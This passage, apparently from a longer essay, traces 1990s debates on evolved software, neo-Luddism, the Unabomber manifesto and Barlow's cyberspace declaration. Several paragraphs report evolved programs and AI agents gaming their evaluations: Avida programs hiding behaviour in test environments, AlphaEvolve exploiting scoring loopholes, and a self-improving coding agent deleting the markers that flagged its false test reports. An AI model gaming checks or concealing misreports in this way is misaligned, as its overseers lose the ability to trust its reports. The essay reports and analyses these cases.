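By 1998 Ray and his colleague Joseph Hart were running the network version of Tierra on far fewer machines than he had hoped for. Its ancestor program, written by hand, had two kinds of "cell", one that reproduced and one that gathered information about conditions on other computers. Evolution preserved this division of labour, which was a respectable scientific result, but the explosion of new forms did not come and the project yielded no usable software.

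### Virtual creatures and a kitten's brain

Two other projects of the 1990s tried to evolve behaviour. In 1994 Karl Sims, a graphics researcher at Thinking Machines, published films of creatures made of jointed blocks that moved in a simulated world with gravity and water. Their bodies and their simple neural circuits evolved together. Sims scored them on swimming, walking, jumping or following a light, and a typical run took about a hundred generations. Some of the swimmers look like snakes or tadpoles. Sims pointed out that he didn't need to understand how the winners worked to evolve them. But he chose which behaviours to score, so this was the artificial selection that Ray had rejected.

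Hugo de Garis, who worked at ATR, the Kyoto research institute that Ray had also joined, was far more ambitious. In the 1990s he promised to build an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. In his CAM-Brain project, small neural networks would grow inside a three-dimensional grid of simple cells, and evolution would select the best. People would then connect thousands of the selected networks into a brain for a robot kitten called Robokoneko.

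An American company, Genobyte, built the special computer for this, the CAM-Brain Machine, and delivered the first one in 1999. Its designers intended it to handle up to about 75 million neurons, in some 64,000 modules. De Garis's team evolved modules, mostly in software simulations, for small tasks such as telling horizontal lines from random noise, but never produced a brain that could run the kitten. ATR closed the project in early 2001, and Starlab, the Brussels laboratory to which de Garis had moved, went bankrupt that June.

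Evolution can improve a module only if somebody has decided what the module should do and how to score it, so de Garis was still left with the hardest part of the design work. The project failed because nobody knew how to do that work for 64,000 parts of a mind, and more neurons would not have helped.

### Kelly's lesson

In *Out of Control*, Kelly argued that engineers had built machines about as complicated as they could manage unaided. They were now planning projects, such as software with tens of millions of lines of code and global communication systems, that he thought were so complex that only evolution could coordinate them. "We can grow rather than make them," he wrote of artificial life and artificial intelligence.

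Kelly's strongest support came from Danny Hillis, the founder of Thinking Machines, who knew of only two ways to make extremely complicated things, engineering and evolution, and expected evolution to make the more complex ones. Kelly reports in *Out of Control* that Hillis evolved programs to sort numbers, running one on each of his computer's 64,000 processors. Hillis got better results when the tests also evolved, becoming harder as the programs improved. After 10,000 rounds, he had a sorting program that was new to computer scientists and only one step longer than the best that people had written.

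Kelly ended *Out of Control* with nine rules for making something from nothing. One is that a complex system that works has to start as a simple system that works. He wrote that people who try to install "intelligence or a market economy" all at once will inevitably fail. Another rule is that control has to come from the bottom, because when change is fast and varied "only a mob can steer".

Kelly was applying Hayek's idea of spontaneous order to minds. Readers who already believed that a government could not plan a country's steel production readily accepted that the same was true of a laboratory trying to design a mind. But the argument was not simply libertarian, because if a market economy has to grow slowly, reformers cannot create one by abolishing controls overnight, as some were trying to do in Russia when the book came out.

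The comparison with markets also leaves out a difference that matters for safety. An economy and Tierra may both be orderly without a planner, but only the economy's feedback includes human wishes. A market tends to supply what people want because the buyers are people and can refuse to pay. Tierra has no equivalent of a buyer, so a program spreads if it makes more copies of itself, whether or not the copies are of any use to Ray.

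If minds have to be grown, regulating them looks difficult. A bridge inspector can compare the bridge with its drawings and question the engineer who signed them, but a grown mind has no drawings and no engineer who chose its parts, and even a complete list of its instructions may not reveal what it will do. *The dichotomy of design and evolution* (2006), a blog post, calls this "subsystem inscrutability" and gives the example of Hillis's sorting programs, which worked well but had mysterious code. It adds that the same is true of neural networks. Kelly later offered Edge, an online magazine, a law about such trade-offs, *Kellys' First Law*: "Power, understanding, control. Pick any two."

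Yet the makers of a grown mind need not give up control, as Tierra shows. The 45-instruction parasite evolved without Ray designing it, but he designed the language, the reaper and the rules of ownership, and he set the mutation rate. He could stop a run at any time and record every creature's code and ancestry, and he told Kelly that in his world "I'm omniscient". When the two discussed a future in which evolving software would adapt to its owner's habits, Ray wanted the evolution to happen in back rooms, so that a program would be sterile, unable to evolve further, by the time a customer used it.

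A government could make a rule at any of these points, such as limiting the size of an experiment, requiring isolation, or forbidding the sale of programs that still evolve. Medicine regulators already use evidence from trials to approve drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. If Kelly is right, regulators couldn't check a grown mind against its blueprint, which is a serious loss, but most other kinds of regulation would still be possible.

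### Where evolution stalled, and what it rewarded

In Ray's longest experiments, which ran for up to 2.86 billion instructions, creatures of around 80 instructions dominated the soup for a long time before much larger ones of 400 to 800 suddenly took over. Sizes kept shifting afterward, but Ray saw no lasting move beyond this range, and two populations died out when their programs grew too long to copy accurately at the mutation rate he had set.

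In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau and colleagues compared a system much like Tierra with the fossil record and found that successful new forms kept increasing in the fossil record but not in the artificial system. Russell Standish later measured the complexity of Tierra's creatures and found no upward trend either. The most likely explanation for this stagnation is that Tierra's world is so simple that creatures have little left to evolve once they copy themselves efficiently and can exploit or resist their neighbours.

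Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues got further in 2003 with Avida, a successor to Tierra that gives extra processor time to programs that perform logical operations. The hardest operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler ones also earned a reward, but in none of 50 when only the hardest did. This supports Kelly's rule about starting with simple things that work, although people had to choose the steps and the rewards.

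Evolution is also slow. Kelly himself worried that there might not be enough time, and Ray replied that his creatures' generations lasted a fraction of a second. But Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, wrote in *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay for Edge, that evolution has never found a way to be "any speed but very slow".

A more important objection for safety came from the theorist Peter Cariani, whom Ray cites in his own paper. Cariani studied devices that develop their own standards of success, and warned that they would not be useful to people because their standards might diverge from ours. Tierra soon produced an example. In one run, Ray had set the slicer to give each creature processor time in proportion to its size. A creature of 36 instructions evolved that measured itself correctly and then doubled the figure, so it received twice the time it was due, and the mutation spread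 throughout the soup.

Adding a score does not remove the problem. When Sims selected creatures for speed over land, some evolved into tall towers that covered the distance by falling over. In Avida, Ofria wanted to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed those that copied faster. After a while the copying rate in the main population rose anyway. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test environment's inputs, so they passed the test. This is more worrying because the programs understood nothing about tests. Selection could produce the result without any intent to deceive, because what Ofria measured differed from what he wanted.

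### Evolution with language models, and networks that people train

Evolutionary search returned to prominence in 2025, with a language model in place of random mutation. Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve that May. A language model proposes changes to an existing program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. The model's changes often work because it was trained on a great deal of code, so AlphaEvolve avoids the brittleness that Ray needed a special language to overcome. The system found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, where the method known since 1969 took 49. It also improved the scheduling of Google's data centres enough to recover 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity.

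The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented the same month, applies the method to a coding agent, a language model with tools for editing and running software. The agent rewrites its own tools and instructions while the underlying model stays fixed. The researchers kept an archive of versions, including mediocre ones that might lead to better ones, much as Ray had stored his creatures' genotypes. The agent's score on a standard test of repairing software rose from 20 to 50 per cent. That September, Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that had worked on the project, released ShinkaEvolve, an open system that needs far fewer trials.

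These systems work because they use artificial selection, the kind Ray had dismissed. They do best where a computer can check the answer, and even there they exploit faults in the check. When Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in 2025, they had to rewrite some of their scoring programs because it found loopholes in them. Zhang and colleagues asked one version of their agent to stop reporting tests it had not run, and it got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect the false reports.

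Most of the progress in AI came from a different method, one Kelly had written off. He recalled in 1994 that some researchers had hoped reason would emerge from a large enough network of artificial neurons, and added, "That dream vanished as soon as they tried it." The strongest AI systems of 2026 are such networks, with far more connections. For each batch of training examples, their makers calculate how each of the network's billions of numbers should change to reduce the error, then change them all slightly. Evolution by random mutation would have to try changes blindly, and each trial would show only whether the change had helped.

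Kelly was right that powerful AI would be grown and that its makers would not fully understand it, but wrong about how they would grow it and who would be in control. Training at this scale takes enormous data centres, and the few companies that own them choose the examples and the goals and decide when to stop. Most then fix the network's numbers before customers use it, much as Ray recommended. These companies are easier for a government to find than Ray's thousands of volunteers would have been. Officials can also apply some rules without knowing how a model works. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and requires the developer to test it and report serious incidents.

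## The 1995 bet on civilization's collapse and the Unabomber manifesto

In March 1995 Kevin Kelly went to New York to interview Kirkpatrick Sale, a left-wing writer on politics and the environment who hated the lifelike technology Kelly defended. Sale had written *Rebels Against the Future*, a sympathetic history of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and drew lessons from it for the computer age. That January he had smashed a computer with a sledgehammer on stage at a forum held by the magazine Utne Reader. "It felt wonderful," he told Kelly, in an excerpt that Elon University reproduces.

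### The wager

According to Books and Culture, a Christian review magazine, Kelly began by challenging Sale to say what the Luddites had accomplished "other than arson and a lot of vandalism". Sale replied to such questions with a moral case against computers. He said they helped the large forces of civilisation to make money and goods faster, and so to destroy nature faster. Kelly thought this was thirty or forty years out of date. He argued that centralised, uniform machines belonged to the 1950s and that engineers were now borrowing from biology to build decentralised, varied technology. He told Sale that people would choose technology in the end and that the Luddites would be "left behind".

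In his book Sale had written that industrial civilisation would crumble "within not more than a few decades, perhaps sooner". Kelly wanted a date. Sale recalled in *2020*, an essay for CounterPunch (2019), that he had never thought about one. He blurted out 2020, because it sounded familiar from eye tests and seemed far away. Kelly then asked how anyone would be able to tell, and Sale named three conditions, which Elon University records in his own words:

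1. The economy collapses. The dollar, the yen and the mark become worthless, and the disruption is many times worse than in the Depression of the 1930s.
2. The poor rebel. Inside rich societies the poorest fifth rises up, and poor nations rise against rich ones by military or other means.
3. Environmental catastrophes occur on a significant scale. For example, the ozone hole makes Australia unlivable, and new diseases released by deforestation do the same to Africa south of the Sahara.

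Kelly pulled out a cheque for $1,000, made out to William Patrick, who had edited books by both men and later agreed to judge the bet. Kelly bet that in 2020 the world would be "not even close" to what he called "a convergence of three disasters": worthless currencies around the world, serious fighting between rich and poor, and environmental disasters "of some significant size". Sale had little more than $1,000 in his account, but he wrote a cheque too. Kelly called it easy money and said he really hoped he was right, and Sale said he hoped so too.

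Wired printed the interview in June 1995, along with a long, scornful review of the book. In *the two bets*, Karpf says no other book has received so much critical coverage in the magazine's history, and compares this to "moving to Defcon 1 over a flock of seagulls". He thinks Wired's editors attacked environmentalists for worrying about the harms of growth and wanting governments to address them.

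### Patrick's ruling

Patrick sent both men his decision on 31 December 2020. Kelly (2021) published it in full in *Concluding our 25-year Bet*. Patrick scored the bet in three rounds.

Patrick ruled for Sale on the environment. After a year of fires, floods, record heat and the worst hurricane season yet, he found it hard to deny that the world was at least "close to" a global environmental disaster. Kelly easily won on the economy, since the main currencies were sound, the Dow Jones index had recently reached 30,000 and even a pandemic had not produced an unemployment crisis. Patrick called the conflict between rich and poor a toss-up "with an edge to Kirk". He thought the enormous economic gains in China and India favored Kelly, while the long wars in Iraq, Afghanistan and Somalia, the anger of American blue-collar workers, and riots in the United States and Europe favored Sale.

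Sale was slightly ahead on points, but Patrick ruled against him, writing, "So, Kevin wins, but it's a squeaker." Kelly had bet against a convergence, which Patrick took to mean that all three disasters had to happen together, and only one of them had happened.

The other important phrase in the bet, "not even close", helped Sale because it let him win with a near miss. Kelly admitted in the defence he sent to Patrick before the ruling that "close" was a poor word to bet on, since nobody can say where it begins. He considered the environmental prediction half true and the other two plainly false.

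The blogger Rad Geek (2021), in *He Can Only Be Classified As A Cad*, thinks Patrick was far too kind to Sale. More than 25 million people lived in Australia and over 1.3 billion in Africa, so neither was unlivable, and nothing in 2020 resembled a worldwide revolt of the poor. By Sale's own examples, this is right, and he lost all three rounds. Patrick could give him the environmental round only because Sale, after naming two unlivable continents, had fallen back on the vague phrase "environmental catastrophes on a significant scale", and Kelly's wording of the bet was just as vague.

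Sale rejected the ruling, insisting that the world was much closer to his prediction than to Kelly's. Kelly replied that this had been a gentleman's bet and that Sale was "a cad". He had also offered Sale double or nothing, a $2,000 bet on whether civilisation would collapse by 2045, but Sale had declined. A year later, Karpf reports, Sale admitted defeat and agreed to send a cheque to the Long Now Foundation, which Stewart Brand had co-founded and Kelly helped to run.

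### What a bet on collapse can test

The bet turned Sale's vague prophecy into a claim with a deadline and a judge, and the claim turned out to be false. It also tested his belief that the world's crises are so tightly connected that one failure will set off the others. In 2020 a new disease killed millions of people and closed much of the world's economy for months, yet no major currency failed, as Kelly rightly emphasized.

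But the money is weak evidence of how confident either man was. If civilisation had collapsed, Sale would have won $1,000 in worthless dollars. If it survived, he would have to pay. He therefore had nothing to gain, however confident he was. "Nobody is going to win a bet in 2020" if he was right, he remembered thinking. Anyone who bets on the end of the world has this problem, including people who expect AI to cause it. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky found a way round it by paying the pessimist first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 at once, to spend while money still had value, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if hostile AI has not ended the world by 2030.

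The word "convergence" also made the bet much harder for Sale to win than it may have looked. If each of the three disasters had an even and independent chance of happening, the chance of all three would be only one in eight. Sale believed the disasters were connected, which would raise that figure, but he could still have been right about two of them and lost. And since he made up the date on the spot, the result is better evidence about 2020 than about whether industrial society can last. A sympathetic critic at the blog Ecosophia argues that Sale was probably right about the limits to growth and went wrong only in expecting a crash soon. That may be so, but a prediction of decline with no date can never be proved wrong.

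The outcome of a single bet also depends on luck. Kelly admired an earlier wager in which the business professor Julian Simon beat the biologist Paul Ehrlich. In 1980 Ehrlich bet that five metals would become more expensive over the next ten years, and in 1990 he had to pay Simon $576.07. Karpf cites economists who later tested the same bet over every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich's side would have won 63 per cent of the time.

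The bet's most serious limit, given how Kelly explained his victory, is that it could not show why the disasters did not happen. Kelly wrote that Sale had "misjudged our capacity to deal with" problems, by which he mainly meant the ability to invent new tools. But Sale's first example of an environmental disaster was the ozone hole over Australia, and governments dealt with it by phasing out most ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Industry had to invent substitutes, so Kelly's explanation is partly right, but the treaty gave every company a reason to use them. The bet would have had the same result whether markets or regulators had prevented the disasters, though Wired preferred to tell stories about markets doing so.

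Karpf prefers a more generous reading of the bet, which asks whether the world moved towards Sale's pessimism or Kelly's optimism after 1995. He thinks it moved towards Sale's, with more inequality and worse environmental disasters. Rad Geek says global poverty and inequality both fell. They probably mean different kinds of inequality, since the gap between rich and poor countries has narrowed while the richest people within many countries have pulled further ahead. On this more generous reading, the bet is a draw, because the climate is clearly worse but extreme poverty is much rarer.

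### What the neo-Luddites wanted

Sale belonged to the neo-Luddites, a small movement that had named itself five years earlier. Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, had interviewed people made ill by asbestos, pesticides, radiation and faulty contraceptives. In *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990), she compared these people to the original Luddites, whom she saw as desperate people defending their livelihoods and communities.

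Her first principle is that neo-Luddites "are not anti-technology". They oppose technologies that destroy lives and communities, and the view that technological development is the key to social progress. Her second is that all technologies are political. Television entertains people at home, but it also helps corporations expand their markets and shape opinion, and its makers built it to serve such interests. Her third is that personal convenience is too narrow a test of a technology. Someone who cannot live without a word processor should also consider the workers poisoned by chemicals in electronics factories, and ask what society loses and who loses it.

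This third principle is the best part of the manifesto, and many economists would accept it in drier language. The programme that follows is much harder to defend. Glendinning wanted to dismantle nuclear, chemical, genetic-engineering, electromagnetic, computer and television technologies, and replace them with solar, wind and water power, organic farming, and tools simple enough for their users to understand and control. Although she said she was not against technology, this would leave very little of the modern economy. She did not explain who would do the dismantling or how seven or eight billion people would eat afterwards.

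Sale's position was close to hers. He told Ron Chepesiuk of The Sun Magazine in July 1996 that a neo-Luddite regards technology as the main danger to "a sane society" and to the planet. He added a milder practical demand, that people assess the effects of technology and resist it "where appropriate". In The Nation, according to Elon University, he called for an "organic ethos" that would protect the whole community of living things, including humans.

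Sale's survey of the movement, *The Neo-Luddites*, also contains evidence on whether anyone can stop a technology, a question Vernor Vinge had settled in a paragraph. Sale's best case is nuclear power. American campaigners had fought it with marches, lawsuits and scientific papers, and no US utility had ordered a new reactor since 1978. He gave the campaigners much of the credit, though rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand had at least as much to do with it. France and Japan kept building reactors, as Vinge would have predicted, but the delay in the world's largest economy lasted for decades. Sale also listed two projects that Congress stopped funding, the American supersonic airliner and the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas.

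Sale was a lifelong decentralist, not an advocate of regulation. He wanted small communities to govern themselves, and he later campaigned for American states to secede. Glendinning wrote that regulating or banning single products would not be enough, because society needed a new view of the world. So when Wired gave thousands of words to the dangers of technology in 1995, it published an argument between Sale and an editor who trusted networks, neither of whom would have welcomed a regulatory agency. Virginia Postrel, whose book on progress appeared three years later, grouped critics like Sale with big-government planners as opponents of open-ended change.

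### The bombings and the manifesto

On 24 April 1995, a few weeks after Kelly's visit to Sale, a parcel bomb killed Gilbert Murray, who ran a timber industry association in Sacramento. Theodore Kaczynski, a former Berkeley mathematics professor who lived in a Montana cabin without electricity or running water, had sent it. He had already killed Hugh Scrutton, the owner of a computer shop, and Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive. Smithsonian Magazine counts 16 attacks, which killed three people and injured 23. The first hurt a campus security officer in May 1978, according to A&E's *The Unabomber Manifesto* (2025). A 1993 bomb permanently damaged the right hand and eye of David Gelernter, a Yale computer scientist. The FBI called the unknown bomber the Unabomber because his early targets were universities and airlines.

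That year Kaczynski offered to stop killing people if a major newspaper printed his essay, *Industrial Society and Its Future*. The New York Times and the Washington Post agreed to publish it in September 1995. Both cited public safety, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. His brother recognised the ideas and style, and FBI agents arrested Kaczynski in April 1996.

Most of the manifesto's 35,000 words concern psychology and freedom. Kaczynski believed that people need goals they can reach only through serious effort of their own, and that industrial society takes such goals away. In a short passage late in the essay, he supposes that computer scientists build intelligent machines that do everything better than people, and that humans either keep control of these machines or do not.

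Kaczynski argued that if humans kept control of the machines, a tiny elite would run the large systems and no longer need anyone else's work. He thought it impossible to guess what the machines would do if humans lost control. To the objection that nobody would be foolish enough to hand over power, he answered that people would do it gradually, without deciding to and without the machines seizing it. They would let machines make one decision after another because the machines' decisions gave better results. Meanwhile, society would become so complex that nobody could understand the decisions that kept it running. By then people would depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off "would amount to suicide".

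The argument is serious but not new. In a 1909 story, E. M. Forster described a civilisation that could not live without its machine. Unlike Vinge's account, the argument requires neither runaway growth in intelligence nor machines with goals of their own. Each step towards dependence makes sense for the person who takes it, so the drift is hard to resist. The weak point is the assumption that nobody will maintain a working alternative. Airlines have flown largely on autopilot for decades, yet regulators still require pilots who can land the plane. A society could make similar rules for other important decisions, but they cost money, and firms or countries that skip them gain an advantage, at least until something goes wrong.

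Kaczynski ruled out such remedies because he thought the good and bad parts of industrial technology form a single system that cannot be reformed. He believed only a revolution against the whole system would work. His passage on machines supports, at most, limits on how much people delegate, not a revolution. Like Vinge, who had concluded that nobody could stop the machines, Kaczynski left no role for regulators.

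### From Kaczynski to Kurzweil and Joy

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected computers to match human intelligence within a few decades, reprinted the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He named its author only after the passage. Kurzweil agreed that Kaczynski had described real dangers, but thought his cure, a return to nature, was hopeless because there were too many people and too little nature left. He expected humans to escape dependence on machines by merging with them.

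Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read the passage in an advance copy that Kurzweil gave him in 1998. He was shaken to learn on the next page that Kaczynski had written it. His friend Gelernter had been one of Kaczynski's victims, and Joy thought he could easily have been a target himself. Yet he saw "some merit" in the reasoning, and in April 2000 Wired published his article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics above all because their products might copy themselves, which would let a single mistake or malicious person do unlimited damage.

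He proposed that humanity give up the most dangerous of these technologies and limit the pursuit of the knowledge behind them, with inspections modelled on those for weapons. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a strict code of ethics and refuse to work on anything that could cause mass destruction.

Readers of Wired had seen warnings before, usually presented as the opinions of people who did not understand computers. Joy had written much of the software on which the early Internet ran, so readers could not dismiss him with "they just don't get it". Some critics called him a neo-Luddite anyway. His article also reached people who did not read Wired, including members of Congress, who were still discussing it three years later.

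### Whether the bombings discredited critics of technology

Some evidence suggests that Kaczynski made criticism of technology disreputable. In *interview with a luddite*, Glendinning (2012) remembers that the Village Voice printed a cartoon mocking her and her friends, and that New York magazine ran an article called "Die, Computer, Die" that sneered at her adobe house as a "mud hut". Books and Culture noted in 1998 how hard it was to free the word "Luddite" from its association with violence. Sale made things worse for himself by telling readers of The Nation in September 1995 that "the Unabomber and I share a great many views", although he also found Kaczynski's essay badly written and badly argued.

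Yet the mockery predated the manifesto. Kelly asked his question about arson six months before it appeared. The neo-Luddites had also never had so much attention. Glendinning says that requests for interviews came "at a gallop" while the Unabomber was in the news, and that without him a history of a failed English rebellion would have had fewer readers. Bauerlein (1996) reports in *The Luddites are Back* that an unauthorised edition of the manifesto made the best-seller lists. She thought the press soon lost interest without noticing how many other people shared the bomber's doubts about industry. They included workers who had lost their jobs to automation and members of the Lead Pencil Club, a New York publisher's protest against computers.

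The peaceful critics also carried on. Scott Savage, who edited the magazine Plain, had planned a Second Luddite Congress, which met at a Quaker meeting house in Barnesville, Ohio, in April 1996, less than two weeks after Kaczynski's arrest. Christianity Today's *Questioning Progress* describes a delegate who confessed to being "one of the enemy" because he worked for an engineering firm, though nobody treated him as an enemy. Theodore Roszak, the historian who popularized the word "counterculture", admitted in *In Defense of the Living Earth* that he loved films and electricity and admired his word processor, and he thought a neo-Luddite could make such compromises. The encyclopaedia entry *Neo Luddism* lists another gathering, on technology and globalisation, at Hunter College in New York in 2001.

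The bombings probably damaged the word "Luddite", and the radicals who used it, much more than they damaged criticism of technology in general. The strongest evidence comes from people who would never have called themselves Luddites. Between 1998 and 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops, largely because of public opposition. Bill Joy's article quoted the Unabomber at length and asked for whole fields of research to stop, and it made Joy more famous. The bombings may also have made AI researchers slower to discuss machine dependence, since the best-known statement of the idea came from a man who had tried to kill one of their colleagues, but that is harder to establish. In any case the idea recovered. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue at length in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their economy, culture and governments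 to AI through many small, reasonable steps.

Younger critics have also reclaimed the name Luddite. In *Blood in the Machine* (2023), the journalist Brian Merchant presents the Luddites as skilled workers in a fight over who would profit from machines. Teenagers in Brooklyn founded a Luddite Club whose members gave up their smartphones. The fear of violence has returned too. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after a reported threat from a man who had belonged to Stop AI, a protest group that wants to ban superintelligence. Stop AI, which is committed to non-violence, said it had expelled him and warned the police about him.

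## The 1996 Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace

Despite their quarrel, neither Kevin Kelly nor Kirkpatrick Sale wanted a government agency to decide the future of computers. But in February 1996 the American government passed a law about computers. John Perry Barlow, who had done much to spread the word "cyberspace", responded with a short manifesto in which he told governments that they had no authority online. It became the best-known political text of 1990s cyberculture.

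### The law Barlow objected to

President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act on 8 February 1996. Most of its 103 pages dealt with competition in telephone and television services. Its primary purpose was to reduce regulation, as Justice John Paul Stevens later wrote in the Supreme Court's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), but one part, the Communications Decency Act, added regulation. Senator James Exon of Nebraska had proposed its main provisions as an amendment, and the Senate adopted them without a hearing. They made it a crime to knowingly send "indecent" messages to anyone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" sexual or excretory material online where a minor could see it. According to the ACLU, which led the legal challenge, the maximum penalty was two years in jail and a $250,000 fine.

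Barlow was in Davos, Switzerland, for the World Economic Forum, an annual meeting of business and political leaders. According to ECAEF's *Cyberspace at thirty* (2026), he wrote his reply in one sitting and emailed it to 600 friends. In the covering message to *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996), he complained that the Act set a $250,000 penalty for using a swear word online and banned open discussion of abortion. He added that he had heard senators use colourful language in the Senate cafeteria.

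Barlow's claims about the law were less exaggerated than they may sound. The government's expert witness conceded in court that using a word banned from broadcasting could be a felony. The law covered only material that minors could see, but in 1996 this meant nearly everything on the public Internet, because websites had no good way to check their visitors' ages. An old federal law banned sending information about how to get an abortion, and a separate clause of the new law extended that ban to computer networks, though the Justice Department said it would not enforce the clause.

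### Three claims

The Declaration addresses the governments of the industrial world as "weary giants of flesh and steel" and asks them to leave. Barlow made three claims in it:

1. Governments have no moral right to rule cyberspace, because its users never consented.
2. Governments have no means of enforcing their rule there that anyone need fear.
3. The network will form its own social contract, out of ethics, enlightened self-interest and the Golden Rule.

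Any one of these claims could be true without the others. A government may have every right to tax a smuggler it cannot catch, for example, and a community that no government can reach may still govern itself badly. Barlow's anger at the fine fits poorly with his second claim, since nobody needs to protest against a law that governments cannot enforce against them. He partly admitted this by writing that users would continue to consent to governments' rule over their bodies. This was a large concession, because governments could still fine or imprison users for what they did online.

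The third claim restated Hayek's idea of spontaneous order in a grander style. Barlow wrote that the network's unwritten codes already provided more order than any government could impose. He also called cyberspace "an act of nature" that grows through its users' actions, much as Kelly had described minds and markets.

The text spread very fast. Lang's *Souveränität im Cyberspace* quotes a magazine introduction from ten years later that put the number of sites linking to it at more than 20,000. Barlow soon had some doubts about the wording. In a follow-up for Wired, quoted in a May 1996 reprint, *John Perry Barlow's Declaration of Independence for Cyberspace*, he wrote that he might have said some things "more temperately--or not said at all", but that he was not sorry. Greenberg's *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* reported in 2016 that he still stood by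 it.

### Whether governments had the right

Barlow took his argument about consent from Thomas Jefferson. The argument is weak for Americans, who made up most of the Internet's users in 1996 and could vote for the Congress that had passed the law. It is stronger for foreigners, since a user in Finland had no say in an American law that applied to "interstate or foreign communications".

In *Law And Borders*, the American lawyers Johnson and Post (1996) turned this difficulty into a careful argument. They observed that borders make sense for law because an act usually has its main effects near where it happens, but a website in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than one in Belgium does. Minnesota's attorney general had claimed authority over foreign gambling sites because people in Minnesota could open them. Johnson and Post wrote that by this reasoning, Singapore or Iraq could also regulate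 American companies, and every website would have to obey every country's laws at once.

David Johnson and David Post's 1996 paper "Law and Borders" proposed that courts treat cyberspace as a separate place with its own law. Governments would defer to that law under comity, the doctrine by which countries respect one another's legal decisions. Unlike Barlow's declaration, the paper required that online rules not harm the vital interests of people who never go online.

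Jack Goldsmith, a law professor at Chicago, replied in *Against Cyberanarchy* (Goldsmith, 1998). He pointed out that people in an online transaction are still in real places, and that people in one place can harm people in another. Telephones and letters had long raised the same problem, and courts had responded by accepting that several countries may regulate the same act. Johnson and Post thought this absurd, but it was already normal in international business. In one case, the Supreme Court had applied American competition law to London reinsurers because their conduct had substantial effects in the United States, even though it was legal in England.

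Goldsmith also distinguished default laws from mandatory laws. A default law fills gaps in an agreement, and the parties can replace it with terms they prefer. Mandatory laws, such as criminal law and the rules against securities fraud, apply whatever the parties want, usually because they protect somebody else. An online community can sensibly write its own default rules, but its members cannot agree to waive their duties to outsiders, just as two companies cannot sign a contract that permits them to pollute a river.

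This is a convincing answer to Barlow's first claim, and Johnson and Post had already conceded much of the point with their condition about vital interests. Goldsmith argued only that countries could legitimately regulate the Internet, not that doing so was wise.

In *Reno v. ACLU*, the Supreme Court seemed to side with Barlow. Twenty plaintiffs, including his Electronic Frontier Foundation, had sued on the day Clinton signed the Act, and Wired's parent company joined a second suit. On 26 June 1997 the Court struck down the bans on indecent messages and patently offensive displays. Stevens reasoned that someone who writes to a chat group of a hundred people must assume at least one is a minor, so the law would silence the adults too. He added that checking ages by credit card cost more than most non-commercial sites could afford, and that because a message reached the whole country, the most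 easily offended community would set the standard for everyone. He warned that a parent who emailed birth-control advice to a 17-year-old at college could go to prison if the college town disapproved.

The judges did not accept, however, that the government lacked authority over cyberspace. They applied the First Amendment, part of American law, and left the ban on obscene material in force. The plaintiffs had also argued that the Act could not work because so much pornography came from abroad, but the Court declined to decide that question. Barlow had accused Congress of repudiating the Constitution, and the ruling in an ordinary lawsuit supported him on that point.

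### Whether governments had the means

The best evidence for Barlow's second claim came from encryption. The government had proposed the Clipper chip to encrypt telephone calls while letting officials keep spare keys, but the plan was failing before Barlow wrote. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that users could prevent the government from decrypting their calls. The chip attached a block of data to each call so that officials could find the right key, and the receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit number. With only 65,536 possible numbers, a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 40 minutes on average. Few private customers bought the chip, and the administration gave up on it.

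Export controls lasted longer. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, was under criminal investigation for nearly three years after copies reached foreigners over the Internet. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996. MIT Press had meanwhile published PGP's source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover, and anyone abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program. American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein persuaded a panel of appeal judges that source code is a form of speech. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the controls.

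The cypherpunks could fairly claim that events had proved them right, but conditions favoured them. PGP fitted on a floppy disk, the mathematics was public, one programmer could write a working version at home, and large companies wanted the same outcome. Their success shows that governments struggle to suppress a small program that people already have, but it is much weaker evidence about activities that need money, staff or large machines.

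Elsewhere, governments controlled the Internet better than Barlow expected. He wrote that the "guard posts" that China and other countries were building would work for only a short time. Johnson and Post thought such controls would probably be futile, at least for a country that wanted to take part in world trade. China built the most elaborate censorship system on the Internet and still became the world's largest exporter. Most people do not try to get around the censorship, though determined users still can.

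Democracies found ways to enforce their laws as well. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to stop French users from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo said this was impossible, but a panel of experts told the court that the company could locate about 70 per cent of French visitors from their Internet addresses. Yahoo soon banned most such items from its auctions. The court could put pressure on Yahoo without intercepting data at the border because the company had a French subsidiary and wanted to do business in France.

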